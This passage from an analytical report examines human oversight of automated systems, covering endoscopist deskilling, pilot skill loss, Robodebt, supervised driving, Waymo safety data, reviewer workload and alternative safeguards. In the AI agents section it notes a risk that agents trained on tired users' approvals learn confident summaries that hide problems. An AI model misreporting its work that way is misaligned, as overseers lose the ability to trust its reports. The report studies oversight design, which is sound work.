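| Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | More experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

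An odds ratio below 1 means that endoscopists were less likely to find something afterwards. The confidence interval for the Polish fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got the software, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long endoscopists spent looking, and hurried endoscopists would find fewer adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, 8.4 and 12.1 points, which would be expected if those initial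 rates were partly due to luck.

On days with the software, endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of patients, no better than their unaided rate before the software arrived. This doesn't show whether using it weakened their skills. On days with and without the software, they may have become less attentive, or the patients and the pace of work may have changed.

Even if the software caused the fall, the endoscopists probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They had almost 28 years of experience on average, and they still did nearly half of the later colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, which is closer to lost readiness than to lost skill.

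The harm to patients is also unclear. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most for preventing cancer, per colonoscopy after the software arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062). But they found so few that the data are also consistent with a rise or fall of nearly half.

The Norwegian study found no significant change, but its interval for the more experienced endoscopists runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so it does not rule out a loss. A real loss of 4 points would fit within the intervals of both studies. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent, but the two studies' numbers conflict less than their headline findings do.

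The less experienced group's rate appears to have risen by more than 4 points, yet its odds ratio is close to 1 because the statistical model accounts for who did each examination. The three endoscopists with the lowest rates at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's raw average without anyone having improved.

Two differences in design could explain why the studies' results differ. In Poland, endoscopists worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once endoscopists stop using the software. The studies also used different measures. Detection software mostly helps people find very small growths, so an endoscopist who stopped looking hard for these would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian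 one. The more experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Together, the two studies suggest that regular use of the software may make experienced endoscopists less thorough on days without it, but there is no good evidence of a lasting loss. A longer study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years and that endoscopists with high detection rates kept improving. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. But endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the software, which could hide a loss of skill. The Polish study's design is the most relevant to a hospital planning for a software failure, because a failure interrupts regular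 use without warning.

If the Polish result is right, it also suggests that trials of the software may exaggerate its benefit when they start after endoscopists have got used to AI. The software seemed to add 3 points to the detection rate compared with unaided work in the same months, but detection with the software was 3 points lower than in the months before it arrived.

### What pilots forget

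Aviation researchers have studied forgetting for much longer. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills, scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had lasted surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. Flying rules follow a similar pattern. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

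Airline pilots spend much of each flight supervising automated systems. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with various systems switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They mostly kept to the right course, speed and altitude when they flew by hand, although some were rusty.

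The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Seven of the 16 misplaced the point where they had to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. All 16 said they had learned this kind of navigation thoroughly, but none still practised it.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When they blocked the system that measures airspeed, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 slowed down so far that the stall warning went off. Half the pilots triggered it four or more times before they resolved the problem.

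Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group, so their study can't show that these skills had declined, although decline is the most likely explanation for the navigation errors. They also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills, or weaker pilots may be more easily distracted.

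A real crew had faced a similar failure on 1 June 2009, on Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left two co-pilots in charge of the cockpit. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots' control inputs then destabilised the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. BEA (2012), the French accident investigation bureau, found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that failure, and never recognised that the aircraft had stalled.

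The findings on the accident fit the other two problems better than they fit skill erosion, although people often cite it as proof that automation erodes flying skill. BEA listed a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude and in the procedure for unreliable speed readings as one of the contributing factors, which suggests that the pilots had never properly learned what they needed. They were also unprepared when the emergency began. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012) quotes investigators describing the two co-pilots as "completely surprised". A single accident with several causes can't show how common any of these problems is.

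The official response concentrated on training. The Independent reported that the investigators' urgent recommendations in 2011 included mandatory training in manual flying at high altitude. In proposed guidance on stalls, the US aviation regulator called for realistic simulator exercises, practice in coping with being startled, and training at every stage of a career. But pilots can practice manual flying in ways that may not preserve their skills. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study said that they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp but left on the flight director, which calculates the control inputs and displays them for the pilot to follow. Only two ever switched off both. Casner and colleagues think that hand flying with the flight director on is probably not enough to preserve instrument skills, because the pilot is still following instructions.

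Bainbridge expected the fine timing of physical control to deteriorate, but in the aviation studies it lasted better than the skill of working out what is happening and what comes next. This suggests a risk for overseers of AI, whose work relies mostly on the latter skill. The risk may be smaller for some of them, because a caseworker who reads files all day gets some relevant practice even if software writes the recommendations. Casner and colleagues add that their findings apply to pilots who had mastered the skill to begin with.

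### Newcomers whose practice cases are gone

That assumption fails for people who start work after the AI system arrives. Automation may take over the routine cases on which beginners used to learn. In MASAI, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If a trainee's share fell equally, she would need about a year and nine months to read as many scans as her predecessors read in a year. If software cleared the easy scans without a human reader, she would also see few ordinary scans and might never get a firm sense of what normal looks like. These effects on trainees are inferred, and no trial has followed such trainees into independent practice.

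AI could also free up time to train people in these skills, though this argument is equally untested. At about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, a trainee has to read about 7,800 ordinary scans to see 50 cancers. She could see the same number in a teaching set of 100 old scans, with the right answer after each one. An organisation that saves nearly half of its reading time could use a small part of it for such training, but it may not, since the savings are often the reason for buying the software.

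The little direct evidence that exists is not alarming. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who had trained with detection software had better quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so the difference could reflect who happened to be in each group.

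The other evidence comes from the less experienced Norwegians. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the software to teach them something that would last. It raised their detection while it was on, but there was no clear sign of a lasting gain after it was removed. On average, about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, and people at this stage might be expected to improve in that time anyway, so the software may have prevented some learning. They might also have stayed level without it, since Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped rising after their first 300 or so colonoscopies. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so none was a true beginner.

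Neither study tested whether people who learn with AI can recognise when it is wrong. A trainee could find many polyps with the software's help and still not know where it tends to miss them.

### What practice costs

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In medicine, this would mean scheduling some work without AI, but the patients seen at those times would lose its benefits. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20 percent, mainly by helping to find very small growths.

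Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how often people will need the skill. Let s be the share of cases that staff handle unaided for practice, g the gain from AI on each case, d the share of cases that arrive when the AI system is down, and l the loss on each of those cases if staff are out of practice. Counting only failures of this kind, practice pays when

d × l > s × g

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises the share of colonoscopies that find an adenoma from 30 to 36 percent, that the software fails 1 percent of the time, and that endoscopists who never practice without it would find adenomas in only 24 percent when it fails. Doing one colonoscopy in ten without AI to maintain their skills would then leave adenomas undetected in about 6 more patients per 1,000. That is ten times the 0.6 patients per 1,000 whose adenomas would be found during software failures because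 of the practice.

The balance changes if failures are far more harmful than ordinary errors, as in aviation, or if the same skill lets the endoscopist catch the software's mistakes every day. The sacrifice is also smaller where AI adds little, as with the experienced Norwegians. But the formula assumes that practice maintains skill. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations unaided and their detection still fell, so unaided days may not be enough unless people also get feedback on what they missed.

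Simulators put no patient or passenger at risk. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast and accurate reactions required an expensive, realistic one. For radiologists or caseworkers, a set of old cases with known outcomes would be enough, and would mainly take staff time. Choosing what to simulate is harder, because people can't program faults they haven't thought of. In the simulator study, pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots' training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems, including events known to the trainer but not the trainee.

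Another remedy is for people to decide before consulting the AI system, which gives them practice on every case without withholding AI from anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before they look at the system's output, but presents this as part of a conceptual framework, not as a proven way to keep skills. The drawbacks are better known than the benefit. People who have already committed to an answer reject more correct advice. On some tasks, they would also have to do the work twice. An endoscopist typically spends 9 or 10 minutes inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, and a second pass with the software on could nearly double that time.

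Periodic testing won't maintain a skill by itself, but it shows who needs practice. Ordinary clinic statistics are too noisy for this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent in one endoscopist's detection rate, a clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the fall and 800 after it. The Polish endoscopists contributed an average of 76 each. Testing with recorded examinations is far more efficient, because the clinic can choose recordings that all contain known polyps. Someone has to prepare the recordings, staff need time to take the test, and the clinic needs a plan for anyone who fails. People also concentrate harder during a test, so it will be better at detecting a lost skill than at detecting the loss of attention that the Polish researchers suspected.

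### Skills that people can let go

Given these drawbacks, it can be reasonable to let a skill disappear. If an AI system is reliable and a good fallback exists, an organisation may do more good by spending the practice time on something else. The calculation for colonoscopy supports this, at least for finding very small growths. If the software fails, a clinic can postpone non-urgent examinations or accept slightly lower detection for a day.

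Bainbridge accepted a version of this argument. She thought a process should shut down automatically, without waiting for a skilled operator, if shutting it down was simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

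The fallback also has to work despite whatever disabled the main system. When Casner and colleagues made a single altimeter fail, the cockpit had others that still worked, but blocking the airspeed system made all the airspeed displays wrong. A spare display was useless then, so the pilots had to rely on their own understanding of the aircraft. A second AI product would be a similarly poor fallback for a hospital if both products depended on the same faulty scanner or the same network.

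A radiologist who can no longer read a scan unaided can still operate the software and talk to patients, but she can't be expected to find a tumour that the software misses. A hospital could keep a small group of radiologists practised at reading scans unaided and have them audit a random sample, which would cost much less than keeping everyone in practice. It should then stop counting the other radiologists' approval as a check on the software.

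## When does human involvement make the whole system safer?

Adding a reviewer can make each decision more accurate and still leave more people worse off, because an organisation that trusts its review process may take on far more cases. Suppose the invented benefits office decides 100,000 cases a year by hand and gets 3 percent of them wrong. It then buys software that is wrong 1 percent of the time, has staff review the output, and uses the time it saves to decide a million cases a year. If the reviewers catch 30 percent of the software's errors and make none of their own, the error rate falls from 3 to 0.7 percent, but the number of wrong decisions rises from 3,000 to 7,000 a year. The extra decisions may do enough good to justify the extra errors, but the office can't tell from its error rate.

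### Adding up the harm

Review prevents some harm and causes some, so the total has three parts:

total harm = AI errors that get past review × their severity + wrong overrides × their severity + delayed decisions × the severity of the delay

Suppose the software makes 10,000 errors in a million decisions, and the reviewers catch 3,000 and miss 7,000. If they also override 0.2 percent of the 990,000 correct decisions, they add 1,980 errors. If review delays every decision by a day, and a day's delay does a thousandth as much harm as an error, the delays do as much harm as another 1,000 errors. If all errors are equally bad, the total harm is equivalent to 9,980 errors with review and 10,000 without it, so a million reviews prevent only 20 errors' worth of harm.

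Even if review took no time, reviewers would do more good than harm only if they wrongly overrode fewer than one in 330 correct decisions. Wrongly overriding 5 percent of them would add 49,500 errors.

The result is better if the software's errors are worse than the reviewers'. In the table, a missed AI error counts as five times as bad as a wrong override, and the office doesn't hire more reviewers as volume grows. The reviewers properly examine the same number of cases and approve the rest unread, so they catch 3,000 errors in every row.

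| Decisions | Share of AI errors caught | AI errors missed | Harm without review | Harm with review | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 7,000 | 50,000 | 37,980 | 24% |
| 2 million | 15% | 17,000 | 100,000 | 88,980 | 11% |
| 4 million | 7.5% | 37,000 | 200,000 | 190,980 | 5% |

The office could truthfully say in all three rows that a person approves every decision. If all errors were equally bad, review would do more harm than good at 2 million decisions, because everyone would still have to wait for the review.

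The formula treats 7,000 unrelated errors the same as one mistake that the software repeats 7,000 times, but reviewers can do much more about the repeated one. If they have a 30 percent chance of recognising it each time, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will notice it within the first ten cases. This limits the harm only if that reviewer reports the mistake, instead of just correcting her own case, and someone then stops the software.

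### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one mistake for more than four years. It automated decisions on a very large scale, using a fixed rule rather than machine learning. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with those reports. If the figures differed, it automatically raised a debt.

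A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The rule would spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly across the year and treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. An expert witness to the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for students and others who don't work standard full-time hours. The rule was therefore least accurate for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of a year.

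Staff could have found such errors by checking payslips. But the inquiry's report found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during one phase of the scheme (quoted in AIhub, 2023). A law lecturer quoted by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, says the scheme in effect left recipients to prove whether they owed anything. Some of the supposed overpayments dated from 2010–11, so people might have to document earnings from five or more years earlier.

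The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account, reports that debt notices peaked at 20,000 a week in 2017. Estimates of how many people were affected vary, partly because they count different things. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

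The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme's income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. By then the government had settled a class action and, according to an overview from the financial regulator APRA (2024), had reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging.

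People had noticed the mistake long before this. The Greens' account describes a pilot study in 2014 in which averaging produced debts 13 percent higher than manual calculation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunals repeatedly struck down the use of averaging and that several oversight agencies held inquiries, but the scheme continued until 2019. Like the reviewer who corrects only her own case, the tribunal members corrected only the cases before them.

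A human in the loop could have prevented the debts raised under Robodebt only with evidence of what people earned each fortnight. Without it, an official whose job was to apply the averaging rule would have approved the same debts. To stop the scheme, she would also have needed someone with authority to act on what she reported. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who thinks the commission's key message was that there should have been a human in the loop, but its recommendations went further than adding a reviewer. They included a clear way for people to seek review and, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports, a body to monitor automated decisions across government.

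### Drivers who supervise a car

Almost no one checked Robodebt's decisions, whereas a partly automated car has a person watching all the time, but that person may still fail to act. In test-track experiments at Volvo, described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking straight at it, despite reminders to pay attention and instructions about the system's limits. The paper concludes that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. A later analysis of the same drivers found that only those with high trust in the system crashed.

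Even a driver who understands the danger may not have time to respond. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which the automation reached its limits in a bend, and none of the 32 drivers could keep the car out of the oncoming lane. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to start steering, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 33 to 48 metres in that time. When the simulated car braked for no reason, 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although half of the drivers had read about the system beforehand. Drivers may respond differently on a real road, but they seem at least as likely to be slower as faster.

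On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the car in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* as a modified Volvo under computer control with an operator in the driver's seat. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. She was looking down towards where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News.

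The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Fortune (2019) reports that the software first classified her as a vehicle, reclassified her several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking when the computer was driving, because it was incompatible with the company's own system. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months earlier, and that the testing team had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. Without these protections, safety depended on one person staying alert through long periods with nothing to do. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* recommends that designers either avoid relying on the driver or make sure she understands that she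 is driving.

### Cars with no driver

Waymo's robotaxis had travelled 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers 2021 to 2024.

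| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not given |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes that people would normally report to the police | Not given | 68% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that US law requires it to file. It estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and mileage, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 percent that people don't report. Even without this last adjustment, which favours Waymo, its cars had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

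The result for serious crashes is less certain. It implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The difference is large, but three crashes are too few to show which kinds of rare failure remain, and the category combines deaths with serious injuries. The comparison covers city streets where Waymo chose to operate, not freeways. Its benchmark is the average driver, which includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

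Companies also file reports on minor scrapes, so IIHS had to decide which of Waymo's crashes an ordinary person would have reported. It found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco, but its figure covers a different period and only crashes with injuries. IIHS concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale. It also warns that US crash reporting isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage.

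### Can partial automation be worse than either end?

A supervised car can be more dangerous than one that a person drives by hand. Suppose a driver alone hits one in every 1,000 hazards, while the automation fails to handle one in 100. If the supervising driver prevents a crash in 72 percent of those failures, the share of drivers who avoided the object in the Volvo study, the supervised car hits 2.8 hazards in every 1,000, nearly three times as many as the driver would alone. The driver would have to prevent a crash in 90 percent of the failures to match driving by hand. But if the automation failed on only one hazard in 1,000, preventing any of those crashes would make the supervised car safer than driving by hand.

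A supervising driver can make a self-driving car less safe if he intervenes wrongly, or if the company puts weaker software on the road because it counts on him to catch the failures. Uber relied on drivers in this way in Tempe, where it was testing software that it knew needed a human backup. Waymo's cars have no driver to fall back on, so the company has a strong reason to make the software handle failures by itself.

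The evidence does not settle how often partial automation is worse in practice. The Volvo result can't show this by itself, because some people would also hit an unexpected object while driving by hand. IIHS names boredom and excessive trust as risks of the partial systems now on sale, but its comparison covers only driverless cars. Answering the question would require crash rates for manual, supervised and driverless cars on the same roads. In related test-track experiments, drivers did better when an automated car took full responsibility for driving and then explicitly asked them to take over before the obstacle appeared. The middle of the range therefore isn't equally dangerous everywhere, and a clear handover seems safer than constant shared responsibility. (The public tends to blame the supervising driver anyway, as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports.)

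### AI agents and the limits of approval

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, a 20-step task has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error. If a person has to approve every step as a precaution, someone who supervises 50 such tasks in an eight-hour day will receive 1,000 requests, or about one every 29 seconds.

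*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the likely result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It points out that each request requires the overseer to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done. A step that looks harmless alone can also do damage in combination with others. According to research it cites, even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

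They also worry about a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that hide problems. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't measure it.

Software companies provide the best data on what happens when agents produce more than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before accepting it. The average developer's merged pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

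| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that received a written comment also grew, by about two thirds, so people didn't do less reviewing, but they couldn't keep up with the increase in changes.

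This had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures don't capture security incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain. Some of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or its absence may cause harm that takes longer to appear. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so its output probably grew faster than most companies' would.

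Public code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently the people who automate most heavily, the review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was only about 50 percent before coding agents, so AI explains at most part of the difference. Reviewing AI-written code can also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code.

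Senior sign-off, which Amazon has reportedly introduced for AI-assisted changes, puts skilled people in charge but doesn't give them more time. At the output He and colleagues measured, a senior engineer responsible for eight developers would receive about 18 changes every working day, up from eight or nine. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about four and a half hours. If she has two hours, she can either approve most changes unread or delay them. A Straits Times column argues that the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of control. If she approves changes unread, others may check them less carefully because they believe she has already done so. Sign-off makes more sense for the few changes that could do serious damage, such as those to login or payment systems.

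Mitchell and colleagues propose making approval more demanding at such points. Overseers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and would answer questions such as what assumption their approval rests on. This would also leave a record for later audits. They report no trial of the proposal, and the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports it only partly, because forcing people to think may also lead them to reject more correct advice. For a long task, forming an independent view could take as long as doing the work. It is therefore sensible to require a written reason for deleting a customer database, but this would soon become another formality if people had to do it 1,000 times a day.

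Mitchell and colleagues would also let an agent finish a logical unit of work so that a person can review related changes together, and would compare the agent's summary with the raw record of what it did. Other proposals include planting errors, rotating staff, and not letting people give approvals they benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

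### Should high-stakes tools have to be clearly better than people?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that organisations should usually keep automated tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people. They start from the finding that people who monitor a mostly reliable system become complacent, even if they are experts, and that training does little to prevent this. A system that is obviously unreliable keeps its overseers alert, and one that almost never fails does little harm if they stop watching. The most dangerous systems are good enough for people to trust but still make serious errors. People can't reliably catch these errors, so the system has to be safe without their oversight.

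They prefer to split a decision into parts, automate the parts that software can do almost perfectly, and leave the person with real work on the rest. They also allow weaker tools that give the person information she lacks, as long as she stays actively involved, but they urge caution.

The argument explains the Volvo result well, but it roughly equates "better than people" with "almost perfect," and the two are far apart when people perform poorly. In the ALLIANCE trial, physicians with ordinary resources identified an uncommon rheumatic disease on their first guess in only 35 percent of cases. A tool that was right in 60 percent of cases would still be wrong far too often for complacency to be harmless. But even if those physicians accepted everything it suggested, they would be right in 60 percent of cases instead of 35, so waiting for a nearly perfect tool would harm patients.

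An AI system should be compared with the alternative, which may be a tired driver, a rushed caseworker or no doctor at all. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Regulators would have prevented much of that benefit if they had demanded near perfection before allowing the cars on the road.

However, beating a poor human average isn't enough to justify a tool. The comparison also has to include rare, large failures, such as a faulty tool making the same error everywhere, and someone has to measure the human baseline. If the Greens' account is right, Robodebt's planners had a direct comparison with manual calculation in 2014 and should have taken it as a warning.

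The rule may also be too strict for tools that are about as good as people. In the spinal X-ray dataset that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians and an AI system of about equal accuracy did much better together than either did alone. Zerilli and colleagues would place such a system in the dangerous middle. However, the clinicians gave their own answers first and worked on only a few cases, so they had little chance to become complacent. A hospital that wanted to rely on such a gain would need to check whether it was still there after a year.

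### Safeguards other than human review

Reviewing every decision is only one way to reduce total harm, and other safeguards act on different parts of it.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of every decision | Scattered errors that people can recognise | Volume grows, or reviewers share the system's blind spots |
| Limits on what the system may do | The most harmful kinds of error | Someone relaxes the limits to save time |
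| Reversible actions | The severity of each error | Nobody notices the error, or the harm is permanent |
| Monitoring of outcomes | How long a repeated error continues | Managers ignore the results |
| Staged release | How many people a new fault reaches | Expansion goes ahead whatever the results |
| Tested fallback | Harm when the system fails or someone stops it | The fallback depends on the same faulty part |

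Limits on what an AI system can do work even when no one is paying attention. Zerilli and colleagues describe software that New Zealand's public accident insurer planned to introduce for its roughly 2 million claims a year. It could approve a simple claim or pass it to staff, but could not decline one. A faulty model might therefore waste money or delay a claim, but could not refuse one by itself. Robodebt had the opposite design, in which the automated step created the debt and the person charged had to contest it. An AI agent can have similar limits, such as permission to change a copy of a database but not the original.

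Making actions reversible can achieve more than review. In the example of a million decisions, halving the severity of every error would halve the harm from the software's errors, while reviewers who caught 30 percent of the errors would reduce that harm by less than a third, even before counting any mistakes they introduced. A benefits office could make its errors easier to reverse by waiting a month between notifying someone of a debt and collecting it. But people have to learn of an error in time to use the delay, and some harm is permanent. The Australian government couldn't undo what its debt notices had done to people, even though it could cancel the debts and return the money.

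Monitoring is the better defence against repeated errors. Suppose an update makes the office's software wrong in an additional 5 percent of cases, or about 137 a day. If no one stops it for a year, it produces 50,000 more errors. If reviewers correct 30 percent of these but don't report a pattern, 35,000 remain. If staff instead thoroughly investigate 20 randomly chosen decisions a day, and raise an alarm when they find at least five errors in a week, they have a 93 percent chance of detecting the fault in its first week, after fewer than 1,000 additional errors. A false alarm would occur about once every 17 months. Monitoring takes 7,300 careful checks a year instead of a million hurried ones. It works only if staff can recognise the errors and someone has agreed in advance to stop the software when they raise the alarm.

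A staged release limits how many people a new fault can affect. If an office first uses a new version on 1 percent of a million cases, even a fault in every case affects only 10,000. But the office needs to define, for each stage, a result that would stop the next. Robodebt also began as a pilot, and the government expanded it in successive budgets. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that the technology company Cognizant gives its AI agents more autonomy as trust in them grows, moving from human sign-off on transactions to human review of flagged exceptions. Low error rates in random checks would be a better reason to expand than trust that comes from people approving requests without reading them.

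Finally, someone has to be able to stop the system without causing worse harm. An office that once decided 100,000 cases a year by hand can't handle a million that way when its software fails. It needs to know beforehand which payments should continue automatically, which cases staff will handle first and which can wait. Switching the software off for one ordinary morning would test this plan.

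## What does the law require of the person in the loop, and who answers for errors?

An organisation can't always choose among these safeguards, because the law may require a person to take part. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities, separates two legal roles for human review. Review can determine whether a decision counts as automated, and an organisation may owe people a review of decisions that are automated. For example, a bank clerk plays the first role when examining a loan refusal before it goes out, and the second when reconsidering an automated refusal after the applicant complains.

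### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company or public body can make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

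Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a bank can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having a clerk click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

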